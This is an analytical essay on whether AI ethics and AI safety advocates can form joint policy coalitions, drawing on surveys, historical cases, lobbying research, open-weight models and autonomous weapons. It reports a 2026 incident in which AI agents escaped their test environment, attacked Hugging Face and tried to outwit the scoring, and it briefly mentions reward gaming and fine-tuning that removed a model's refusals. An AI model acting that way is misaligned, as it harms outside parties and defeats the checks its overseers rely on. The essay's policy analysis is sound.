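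The conditions are less independent than they look. Nobody can work through a deep moral disagreement in the three weeks before a vote, so a close deadline makes almost any such disagreement intractable. Urgency alone is then nearly enough to justify leaving the disagreement unsettled, and people who want to avoid an awkward argument can do so by declaring an emergency.

Stix and Maas also warn that if the groups rush into an agreement on one policy, they may cut short a conversation that would have led both to prefer another. For instance, they might quickly agree on labels for political posts written by AI, when a longer discussion would have convinced both that platforms should verify who runs each account. Stix and Maas therefore call incompletely theorized agreement a stopgap and expect the deeper debate to continue.

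They also admit that recommending such agreements for AI policy assumes that its problems are urgent and its debates intractable, and that other people might contest either judgement. They defend these assumptions by saying that many scholars of AI policy probably share them. That fairly describes their readers in 2021, but it is not evidence that the assumptions are true.

### What the disagreement is about

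Whether a disagreement is intractable depends on its subject. Stix and Maas distinguish epistemic, normative and pragmatic differences. Epistemic differences are about how much uncertainty people should accept before they act, and what counts as evidence. Suppose two advisers agree that a planned model has a 2% chance of helping someone make a biological weapon. One would delay the release, while the other would want a demonstration of the danger before acting. Further research will not settle their disagreement unless it changes the 2% estimate.

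Other epistemic disputes depend more on facts. Researchers have observed many failures in existing systems, such as programs that score well on a task without doing it. Stix and Maas ask whether these failures are small-scale versions of the difficulty of giving a far more capable system the right goals, or whether that extrapolation is unwarranted. Tests on successive generations of AI can help answer this, though people with different standards of evidence may interpret the same result differently.

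Prunkl and Whittlestone are more useful on normative differences, which are about what matters morally. Of their four dimensions, capabilities and impacts are both about time, while certainty and extremity have more to do with motive. People usually have to choose between working on the largest possible harms, which are speculative, and working on well-understood problems, which are smaller. Prunkl and Whittlestone think this tension may be a central cause of the division.

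A moral commitment can override the tension. A researcher who believes that the worst off come first is likely to study AI and global inequality, however certain or extreme she thinks other dangers are. No experiment could show that she is wrong. The word "intractable" best fits her disagreement with someone who puts the number of lives first.

Five years have passed, so we can now check the pragmatic question of whether early policy still matters later. Stix and Maas mention a Californian law that requires automated accounts to identify themselves. The law covers what an account does to people, whatever software runs it, so it has not become obsolete even though language models are now much better. The European Commission's draft AI law of April 2021 held up less well. It sorted systems mainly by their intended use, and legislators later had to add rules for general-purpose models, which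 have no single use. Early policy can last, but how long depends heavily on how its drafters define its subject.

### How far apart the groups are

If the two groups rarely worked together, that would be some reason to expect their disagreements to last. The largest study of their collaboration is *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, in which Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller examined who writes papers with whom. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025 and kept those with at least one term from a list of 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. They then had a language model remove papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

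Roytburg and Miller classed a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if all its matching terms came from one list, and as mixed otherwise. Only 609 papers, or 9.5%, were mixed. They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking those who had written together. They report that 83.1% of the links join authors from the same group. If authors were paired at random, only about half of the links would.

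The divide between the two fields is probably smaller than 83.1% suggests. Among authors with two or more papers, 51% had used terms from both lists, and Roytburg and Miller classed them as mixed. They report that 73.5% of safety authors' links go to other safety authors and 68.2% of ethics authors' links go to other ethics authors. These rates produce the overall 83.1% if there are no links to mixed authors, so Roytburg and Miller seem to have either left mixed authors out of the calculation or assigned each of them to a side. Either way, the overall figure hides the authors who are hardest to place. The mixed label is admittedly broad, since one paper that mentions both "interpretability" and "copyright" is enough to qualify an author.

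Other measurements in the study show a narrower gap. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author are connected, compared with 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors. Within seven steps, cross-group pairs differ from the average for within-group pairs by one percentage point, which is not statistically significant. Roytburg and Miller also stress that contact depends on a few people, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the groups. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of this dependence therefore comes from a few people having very many coauthors, and little from the division between ethics and safety.

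Co-authorship is also weak evidence of policy views. Two researchers may never write together because one studies hiring data and the other the inner workings of neural networks, yet still support the same bill. Surveys of people's beliefs are more direct evidence, but none of the large ones compares ethics advocates with safety advocates as such.

Field found two clusters of belief among his respondents. People in one tended to see AI as a tool that its users can switch off, and people in the other expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Despite this split, about 77% of all respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Since these figures sum to more than 100%, at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

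Field's results also bear on whether talking would help. Sixty-three per cent of his respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Many arguments for concern rely on this idea, which is that systems with very different goals would all have reason to preserve themselves and acquire resources. The least concerned respondents tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. If unfamiliarity causes the lack of concern, a few hours' reading would resolve part of the disagreement, and Stix and Maas's worry about cutting the conversation short is serious. But the causation may run the other way, since people who find a subject far-fetched tend not to read about it. The sample is also weak. About one in ten of the 1,090 people Field invited replied, and only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

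Much larger surveys by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, suggest that many researchers hold both sets of concerns. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers, and more than half thought that false information, authoritarian control of populations and worsening inequality each deserved substantial or extreme concern. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

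The next round, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, dates from December 2024, though AI Impacts published it only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power had doubled in a year, from 5% to 10%. Answers varied widely, with 51% of respondents putting the chance at 10% or more and 26% at 25% or more. One in ten invited researchers replied, and AI Impacts thinks people at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it drew its list from.

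These surveys give little support to the idea of two opposed camps, at least among AI researchers generally. But researchers with similar training and access to the same publications give probabilities that differ by a factor of ten or more, which suggests that nobody has evidence strong enough to settle the disagreement soon.

### Urgency since 2021

When Stix and Maas wrote, they could say only that some AI researchers expected machines to match people at most tasks within five decades. Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys have since moved their forecasts earlier. The surveys ask when there will be a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2059 in 2022, then fell to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024, as Portfolio reports. These dates depend heavily on the wording. When asked the similar-sounding question of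 when every occupation would be open to automation, the 2024 respondents answered 2098. The fall since 2022 is better evidence than any single date because respondents answered the same question each time.

An incident in July 2026 added to the argument for urgency. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents got out of their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study the risks of advanced AI, to investigate. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack, according to the Czech news report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* (SMARTmania). The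 agents' main purpose was apparently to learn how the test was scored and to outwit it.

In 2021, most people would have called this breach a long-term concern. It now falls near the near-term end of three of Prunkl and Whittlestone's four dimensions, because the systems exist, the effects were immediate, and investigators have documented what happened. The two groups can still disagree about the fourth, extremity. A safety advocate sees the breach chiefly as a sign of what more capable agents might do, while an ethics advocate sees a company that ran a dangerous experiment and let the damage fall on a business that had never agreed to take part. Both can demand that developers contain such tests and report their failures.

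The breach does not settle the epistemic question that Stix and Maas raised about extrapolating from present failures. The agents were trying to raise a test score, and nobody has shown that they wanted power or meant any harm. A safety advocate can reply that she never predicted malice, and that she worries about systems that would break into another company for a score. A sceptic can still argue that OpenAI built a poor enclosure and should build a better one. Unlike in most such arguments in 2021, both sides now have the same facts, but they disagree about what those facts show.

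Stix and Maas's condition also requires that people share the urgent problem. A panel run by two MIT research groups, MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative, gives some idea of how far experts share one. The organizers asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 risks, from discrimination and loss of privacy to weapons. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's reasoning and then revise their answers. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the panel judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The threshold for a catastrophe was fairly low. Besides more than a million deaths, it included losses of more than 100 billion dollars, which a single hurricane can cause.

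The experts agreed much less about which risks came first. When they named their top three, weapons and cyberattacks ranked highest at 26.8%, followed by power centralization (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6%). Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%. Ethics advocates and safety advocates could each find their own concerns near the top of this list, so the results support Stix and Maas's view that AI policy as a whole is urgent. They give weaker support to the claim that any particular problem is urgent for everyone, which a joint policy needs. Disinformation and the loss of shared reality come closest to being such a problem, because the groups can pursue both with the same measures.

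### Whether faster progress narrows the disagreement

Faster progress has made some of the old arguments pointless. People who thought advanced AI too remote to deserve attention now have to explain why the breach of Hugging Face is not evidence against their view. Some of the old vocabulary is outdated too. In 2018, loss of control was the standard example of a long-term concern. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, said in September 2026 that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

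Shorter timelines also weaken one of the moral disagreements. Baum had attributed the priority safety advocates give to catastrophe to their belief that future lives count equally. But if a catastrophe may come within a few years, it threatens most people alive today, so someone who thinks that people owe more to the living than to the unborn also has reason to care about it. She may still think it very unlikely, but that is a disagreement about probability, which evidence can inform. Shorter timelines do not affect the other moral question, whether the worst off come first. A woman who lost her benefits because of a faulty algorithm has certainly been harmed, and a small chance of disaster for everyone, however near, does not show that her case should wait.

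The two sides may now be no closer on probability than before. The median in the AI Impacts survey doubled between 2023 and 2024, but the answers could still be as spread out as ever. Even safety researchers differ widely. In interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research released in 2026, Geoffrey Irving put the chance of human extinction at about one half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. SMARTmania notes that Palisade itself calls its interviewees unrepresentative. Still, two people who both regard AI as an extreme danger can disagree enough about the probability to want different policies.

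AI progress has therefore changed what people disagree about more than it has reduced the disagreement. They argue less about whether dangerous systems will arrive and more about how dangerous the present ones are, who should answer for them, and how much of today's policy they should displace. Questions about power and distraction, which lead some ethics advocates to refuse joint work, become more pressing when the companies that build the systems also warn about them.

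Progress also affects intractability in two opposite ways. Each new incident adds evidence, so questions that nobody could answer in 2021 become easier to study. But each new generation of AI leaves less time to study them before someone has to decide. Under Stix and Maas's definition, a lack of either evidence or time can make a disagreement intractable, so a disagreement can remain intractable even as it becomes easier to resolve in principle.

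Extreme urgency can make agreement harder. Someone who expects serious trouble in twenty years has time for modest measures that ethics advocates also want, but someone who expects it in two may think those measures waste the remaining time. When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called in September 2026 for a slower pace of development, Irving thought this was too little and said that companies could stop on their own. A campaign to make them stop would take a lot of resources, and an ethics advocate who puts the danger at one in a thousand has little reason to join it unless she wants the companies to stop for other reasons.

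## Whether a united community has more influence on policy

An ethics advocate with little reason of her own to join a campaign might still join if a united field has more influence on governments than a divided one. Stix and Maas assume it does, because the time for shaping AI policy may be short and officials may stop trusting experts who quarrel.

Stix and Maas expected official thinking to harden, and they also feared that other networks, such as people who describe AI as an arms race between states, might move faster. This is a good reason to hurry, but it supports unity only if the groups can unite quickly. If two organizations take six months to negotiate a joint position, they lose six months of the time they have before official thinking hardens or other networks gain influence. The late addition of general-purpose models to the European law also showed that official thinking was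 less rigid than Stix and Maas feared.

If the field quarrels, officials may discount its advice as they would an interest group's, instead of trusting it as they would an epistemic community's. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, a study of the experts behind nuclear arms control, says that members of an epistemic community share four things: values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging knowledge, and a policy project. Ethics and safety advocates who reach an incompletely theorized agreement share a policy project but may share little else, since Stix and Maas describe the groups as differing over evidence and over what matters morally. On a strict reading, then, the agreement would make the two groups look like an epistemic community without making them one. Adler's case is more encouraging, because he found that the arms controllers were "an aggregation of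 several factions" with common rivals.

Stix and Maas support their premise with one case in which experts fought and two in which they cooperated.

### Nanotechnology

K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, popularized the idea of nanotechnology in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined machines called assemblers that would build objects molecule by molecule, and he warned that self-copying versions might spread out of control. Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought assemblers were impossible. He argued that a machine's fingers, being made of atoms, would be too thick to work in the tiny space where a reaction happens, and that the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers and that enzymes in living cells already put molecules together. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and cannot make steel.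 Their exchange, printed in *Chemical & Engineering News* on 1 December 2003, ended with Smalley accusing Drexler of scaring children.

The two men agreed on nothing, and Stix and Maas see a missed opportunity for the field to press politicians for responsible development. But politicians still supported the field. On 3 December President George W. Bush signed a law authorizing about 3.7 billion dollars for nanotechnology research over four years. The law also required the government to consider the research's ethical and environmental effects. The division did hurt Drexler's side, which had less scientific standing. An earlier version of the bill had called for a study of his kind of molecular manufacturing, but the final version called instead for a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves without a machine to place them.

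It is also unclear how divided the field was. Stix and Maas take their account from a 2011 article by Sarah Kaplan and Joanna Radin, who assigned much of the responsibility to magazines like the one that staged the exchange. Kaplan and Radin argued that editors turned many uncertainties into two opposed camps because a fight attracts readers. Drexler and Smalley disagreed about whether anyone could build a certain machine, not about policy, and both could have backed safety tests for the tiny particles that manufacturers were already putting into sunscreen. So the case shows a loud dispute crowding out a practical question, but offers little evidence that unity would have changed the law.

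### Asilomar

In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and a group of colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They feared, for example, that someone might put genes from a tumour virus into bacteria that can live in the human gut. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed after three and a half days that most of the work could resume, with precautions matched to the estimated danger. Laboratories would use physical barriers and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and nobody would yet attempt the riskiest experiments.

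The participants reached this result for different reasons. Some feared an epidemic. James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 appeal but now thought the pause pointless. Lawyers told the meeting that scientists might have to pay damages if an experiment injured someone, and many participants wanted to regulate themselves before a legislature did it for them. They could all accept a table of experiments and precautions, and only a few objected to the final statement.

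Critics say the organizers got this agreement by leaving out the harder questions, and the organizers confirm the omission. David Baltimore, one of the organizers, opened the meeting by setting aside biological warfare and the genetic alteration of human beings. Berg later defended the choice by arguing that the laboratory hazards were immediate, while the other questions were far off and scientists could deal with them as they came closer. Safety advocates might recognize this argument, which people used to make against them. Susan Wright, a historian of science, argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that the narrow focus on hazards suited the scientists because it made the matter look like a technical problem that they were the right people to solve.

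The criticism is right about what happened, but it does not show that agreement would have been impossible otherwise, because nobody tried the alternative. Biologists who disagreed about human genetic engineering might still have signed the same table of precautions if the table did not address that subject. The more serious consequence was that the meeting settled who would decide. When gene therapy became practical, scientists and officials were already used to treating new genetic techniques as questions of laboratory safety, so people with other objections first had to argue that those objections were relevant.

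Stix and Maas also credit the conference with encouraging public discussion. Some of it came from people the scientists had not invited. In 1976 Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, challenged Harvard's plans for a new laboratory, and the city suspended the more hazardous experiments. After months of study, a panel of residents with no expertise in the subject recommended allowing the research under somewhat stricter rules than the national ones.

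Unity probably did help the biologists. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, turned their recommendations into guidelines in 1976, and anyone who wanted its money had to follow them. But the agency already had a committee on the subject before the conference met, and it could impose rules without a vote in Congress. When members of Congress proposed laws in 1977 and 1978, many of the same scientists lobbied against them, and none passed. The biologists were mainly asking a friendly agency to let them regulate themselves, whereas ethics and safety advocates usually want governments to regulate other people, including some of the richest companies in the world, which will lobby too.

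### The missile treaty

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited the systems that the United States and the Soviet Union could build to shoot down each other's nuclear missiles. The reasoning was that each country has less reason to strike first if both remain open to retaliation. A country able to stop a few dozen missiles could hope to destroy most of its rival's weapons on the ground and shoot down the rest. The rival knows this, so it builds more missiles, and in a crisis it may fire early for fear of losing them.

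According to Adler, American experts developed this theory, the American government chose it as the basis for negotiations, and it spread to the Soviet Union, whose leaders had at first seen nothing wrong with defending their own cities. Stix and Maas attribute the experts' success partly to their high level of consensus on concrete goals. Adler's notes describe considerable disagreement beneath that consensus. Scientists who generally wanted disarmament agreed to support arms control as a temporary measure, and the peace organization SANE sometimes helped the arms controllers despite having a radically different vision.

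Supporters of arms control disagreed even about what causes war. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, describes three theories. People who blame groups that push states into war tend to favour disarmament. People who blame the weapons want stability, so that nobody gains by firing first, while people who blame aggressive states want an advantage over them. He finds that successful arms agreements have served several purposes when there was no consensus on one, and that supporters of the 1972 treaty managed to advance disarmament, stability and advantage together. This is the historical case closest to what Stix and Maas propose, because people with incompatible theories of war backed the same limits on weapons.

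Nuclear policy experts were publicly and bitterly divided over missile defence. When President Richard Nixon proposed a system called Safeguard in 1969, Jerome Wiesner, a former presidential science adviser, campaigned against it. Albert Wohlstetter, whose studies of how easily an enemy could destroy bombers and missiles had shaped the field, defended it. The Senate split 50 to 50 on an amendment to stop Safeguard. The United States and the Soviet Union still signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty less than three years later.

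Open dissent was also sometimes necessary. *Invoking the Experts*, a chapter of Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel's *Advice and Dissent* (1974), recounts how John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, cited an expert committee's report in support of Safeguard. Sidney Drell, a physicist on the committee, protested that it had never made the recommendations Foster attributed to it. If the committee's members had put unity first, the official version of their advice would have gone unchallenged.

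Other causes could also explain much of the result. Safeguard was expensive and might not have worked, and people in several American cities had objected to nuclear-armed interceptors near their homes. Soviet leaders had their own reasons to avoid a technological race. Experts supplied the idea that made a treaty seem sensible, but both governments had to want one. Expert agreement was not enough in an earlier episode that Stix and Maas mention. In 1946, politically active atomic scientists largely agreed that nuclear weapons needed international control, but the American proposal for it, the Baruch Plan, failed because the Soviet Union rejected it.

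### Evidence from lobbying

Three hand-picked cases cannot show how often unity works. Political scientists have studied many more coalitions and have asked whether those with dissimilar members do better, which is closer to the question here.

Phinney (2017) argues in *Strange Bedfellows* that, in the years before the American welfare reform of 1996, groups representing poor people made up for their lack of money by working with diverse partners, which let them combine different resources and convey information to legislators. They chose their partners issue by issue. One dispute from that reform closely fits Sunstein's account. Some Republicans wanted to deny extra benefits to women who had another child while on welfare. Anti-poverty groups objected that this would hurt children, and anti-abortion groups that it would lead more women to have abortions. The Senate removed the requirement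 from its bill in September 1995, and the final law left the choice to the states. The alliance had no power over the rest of the law, which ended the federal guarantee of cash aid to poor families that the anti-poverty groups had wanted to keep.

Phinney's study of a single law can show how such an alliance works but not how often one succeeds. Junk (2019), in *When Diversity Works*, compared 122 coalitions on 50 political issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. She measured success by whether a coalition got the policy it wanted, and diversity by the range of economic and social interests among its members, such as business associations and charities. More diverse coalitions did significantly better on issues that many advocates were lobbying about, but they did worse on issues that few were lobbying about. Junk's explanation is that politicians worry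 more about a backlash when many groups are watching, so evidence of broad support matters more to them. She also argues that heavy competition gives dissimilar groups a reason to overcome the difficulty of working together, which otherwise outweighs the benefit.

American evidence is mostly consistent with Junk's finding on crowded issues. Geoff Lorenz, a political scientist, summarizes his research in LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*. He examined more than 4,700 bills from 2005 to 2014 to see which ones a congressional committee took up, the stage at which most bills die. Bills with support from many different industries and causes had a better chance. The number of supporters did not help, and large coalitions tended to do slightly worse than small ones when other things were equal. Large campaign contributions made no measurable difference either.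 Lorenz suggests that committee chairs, who have time for only a few bills, read diverse support as a sign that a bill can survive the later stages. Diversity mattered more when neither party controlled the whole government, because a bill then had to please more kinds of people. His data came from a monitoring group that followed only about a fifth of bills and favoured prominent ones, so his result applies mainly to the kind of issue on which Junk also found that diversity helps.

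Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, studied influence on agencies rather than legislatures. She examined comments co-signed by organizations on nearly 350 proposed federal rules between 2005 and 2015, and found that agencies favoured the recommendations of coalitions with many kinds of organization. Bipartisan coalitions and business-dominated coalitions had no such advantage. Her result is relevant to AI standards because agencies write most of the detailed rules that follow a statute.

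These studies do not prove that a coalition's diversity causes its success. Groups may avoid bills that are likely to fail and support those that are likely to pass, so a bill's prospects could explain its coalition's diversity. Groups may also recruit unlikely allies only when a bill is in trouble, which would make diversity look less useful than it is. Still, the studies make it hard to believe that greater unity among experts always brings more influence.

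### When a second signature adds something

An official can learn more from two endorsements than from one, but how much more depends on how the groups reached them. Suppose she thinks a proposed rule is equally likely to be good or bad, and that either group would endorse a good rule 80% of the time and a bad one 40% of the time.

- If one group endorses the rule, the chance that it is good rises from 50% to 67%.
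- If the other group endorses it too, after making up its own mind, the chance rises to 80%.
- If the other group opposes it, the chance falls to 40%.

So a split is worse than silence, as Stix and Maas feared. But if the official learns that the second group signed only because its ally had promised to sign something else in return, she learns nothing from the signature and returns to 67%. A united front is informative only if its members would have supported the measure separately. Incompletely theorized agreements meet this condition when each group has its own reason to support the measure. A known history of quarrels may even help by making collusion less plausible.

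Matt Grossmann's 2025 podcast episode *Counterproductive interest group polarization* presents Jesse Crosson's finding that American interest groups increasingly take positions outside their expertise to keep their party's allies together. An official who sees a civil liberties group endorse a tax bill will reasonably wonder why. Officials would have the same doubt about an AI coalition whose members backed each other's whole programmes, for example if fairness auditors endorsed limits on computing power they had never studied.

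It is also unclear whether ethics and safety advocates count as diverse. Researchers who measure diversity look for differences such as those between employers, trade unions and charities. To a legislator, two groups of academics and campaigners who both want to restrain AI companies may look much the same, even if they have a low opinion of each other. A joint letter from them would impress her less than one also signed by a teachers' union, an association of small software firms and a church.

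Experience of working together may also affect a coalition's influence. Records of which groups supported and opposed each bill in California's legislature from 1997 to 2018 include many organizations that represent racial minorities. Bills with diverse support were generally more likely to pass. But the minority organizations gained less than others from coalitions that were both very large and very diverse, except where the members had often taken the same side before. The pattern may differ for AI, but a first joint campaign by two fields that rarely write papers together would start without such a record.

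### The case for separate campaigns

Campaigners who stay apart can help each other. Herbert Haines, an American sociologist, found in 1984 that moderate civil rights organizations had received more money from outside donors in the 1960s as militant ones became more prominent. Donors seem to have preferred the moderates once they saw the militants as the alternative. Haines called this a positive radical flank effect, and said there could also be a negative one, in which militants discredit the whole movement. In a 2022 paper, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the idea in online experiments with almost 2,800 people. Participants supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used extreme tactics such as destroying property. A more extreme agenda without such tactics did not have this effect.

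The evidence on violence is less favorable. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock compared nonviolent mass campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that those with an armed group fighting alongside them were no more likely to succeed on average. For AI, the experiments suggest that a demand from safety advocates to halt development will not by itself make a modest testing rule look more attractive. But it need not harm the rule either, and if the field agrees on only one demand, officials have nothing else to compare it with.

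Separate work also suits subjects that few people are lobbying about. Junk's results suggest that the two groups would gain little from negotiating a common text on an obscure technical standard for recording AI incidents. They could send separate submissions that happen to agree, which would give the official reading them two independent endorsements. A joint position is worth the effort on a major bill that companies, unions and publishers are all fighting over, particularly if the groups can bring in allies whose interests plainly differ from theirs, and if the people with the power to pass the bill are looking for a reason to do so.

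## The policies the agreement was meant to support

Stix and Maas gave each of the four policy areas in their paper a short paragraph and drafted no rules. The European Union has since passed binding law on public debate and on manipulation and surveillance, and its law addresses the publication of risky research to a limited extent. Military AI, where the two groups had already cooperated for years, still has no dedicated treaty. There is no evidence that the paper caused any of this, and many of the efforts behind these laws and talks began before it was published.

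### Publishing risky research

Suppose a university laboratory trains a program to guess people's ethnicity from photographs of their faces. An ethics advocate worries that police could use it to track a minority. A safety advocate may have little to say about this program, but she wants researchers to get used to asking who could misuse a result before they publish it, because a future result may be a system that could do enormous damage in anyone's hands. Stix and Maas thought both concerns could support the same precautionary norms.

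NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, had already tried such a norm. For its 2020 meeting, it required authors to add a statement on the wider effects of their work, good and bad, and let reviewers flag papers on ethical grounds. Of more than 9,000 submissions, the organizers rejected four for ethical reasons and conditionally accepted seven. In a 2021 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Prunkl and colleagues warned that authors might treat the statement as a formality because they had little training in predicting social effects and little reason to spend time on them.

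In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist. Authors say whether their paper discusses possible harm to society, and they may answer no if they explain why. A later version added a question about whether they have put safeguards on models or data with a high risk of misuse. A checklist is easier to rush through than a written statement, but the safeguards question concerns something authors control. They know whether they have put a trained model on a public website, though few can predict how society will use a new algorithm.

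How a developer releases a model usually matters more than what the accompanying paper says about it. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This approach became known as staged release. With GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI kept the model on its own computers and let customers use it remotely.

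The dispute since then has been about weights, the billions of numbers adjusted in training that make up most of a finished model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's knowledge, change it and pass it on, and the developer cannot take it back. Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody posted them on a public forum. That July, Meta let almost anyone download the successor, Llama 2. Simon Lermen and two colleagues then retrained the largest Llama 2 chat model for less than 200 dollars, and the retrained model refused hardly any of the harmful requests they tried.

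The image generator Stable Diffusion shows how openness can aid both accountability and misuse. Its developers trained it on pictures from LAION-5B, a public list of links to billions of images. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory could therefore check the list, and in December 2023 he reported that it led to more than a thousand verified images of child sexual abuse. The generator's weights became public in August 2022, so offenders could adapt it on their own computers to make new abuse images, and no company could cut them off.

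Thiel needed the data, while the offenders needed the weights, which a developer can publish separately. Some of the disagreement over openness therefore disappears once people say which they mean, but some remains because other audits do need the weights. The dispute also doesn't simply divide ethics advocates from safety advocates. Many ethics advocates value open models because outsiders can examine them, but fake pornography of women is often made with open image generators. Many safety advocates fear open weights, but safety researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks depend on them.

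Both groups could support a rule requiring developers of the most capable models to publish an account of the training data and give outside researchers several months with the model before releasing its weights. Ethics advocates would get an independent audit, and safety advocates would get a delay before an irreversible step. The two groups would probably disagree if the researchers found that the model, once retrained, gave useful help with a dangerous virus. Safety advocates would want to keep the weights secret permanently. Ethics advocates might agree about the virus, but permanent secrecy would leave a few companies in sole control of a technology everyone else depends on, which is much of what they object to.

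Ethics and safety advocates may also disagree about the evidence on open-weight models. In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that the right measure is marginal risk, meaning the risk that open weights add beyond what people can already do with closed models and an internet search. They found that most of the research they reviewed, which covered several kinds of misuse, had not measured this. A safety advocate can accept the measure and still object that it works only for models that already exist. If the first model with a large marginal risk is open, people will learn about the risk after its weights have spread.

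Governments have mostly let developers decide whether to publish model weights. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. It exempts open models from some documentation requirements, unless they are powerful enough to count as a systemic risk, and it does not ban publishing weights. In the United States, a Commerce Department agency concluded in July 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, and a year later the Trump administration's AI plan encouraged open models. In August 2025, OpenAI released a model with open weights. Before the release, it trained a copy to be as dangerous as it could in biology and hacking, and judged that the copy still fell short of the company's threshold for high risk. This was a more demanding precaution than OpenAI had taken with GPT-2, but the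 company chose, ran and judged the test itself.

### Military AI

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once a person switches it on. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator may not know exactly what, when or where the weapon will strike. A drone whose pilot remotely chooses each target is not autonomous in this sense, and an autonomous weapon does not have to use AI.

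Ethics and safety advocates were both working on autonomous weapons before 2021, and Stix and Maas cite that work as existing cooperation. They name the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit best known for its concern with catastrophic risks. The main campaign, Stop Killer Robots, grew out of human rights and disarmament organizations. Human Rights Watch (2024), one of its founders, describes it as a coalition of more than 250 groups.

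An ethics advocate thinks first of the people autonomous weapons will kill. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement by three rights organizations, warns of unlawful killings, biased algorithms and a loss of accountability. For instance, a system that learned what a fighter looks like from pictures of young men in one region may treat every young man there as a fighter, and a court may then find nobody to hold responsible. A safety advocate is more likely to think about an arms race that puts lethal force under the control of unpredictable machines, and about two such systems escalating a clash faster than their commanders can stop it.

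The General Assembly's 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons contains both kinds of reason. It lists the risks of humanitarian crises, an arms race, miscalculation and the spread of the weapons to armed groups, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). A government can vote for it because of any one of them. Campaigners also borrow each other's vocabulary. In November 2026 a deputy director at Human Rights Watch spoke of the "existential dangers" of autonomous weapons, and Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, complained that they "enable atrocities", according to Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

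Stop Killer Robots wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the others. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which watches over the laws of war, proposes almost the same rule. It would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and restrict the rest, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. Neither rule depends on a view about superhuman AI or about which harms come first.

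Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one state can block a proposal. In November 2023 they asked a group of government experts to work out elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be legally binding.

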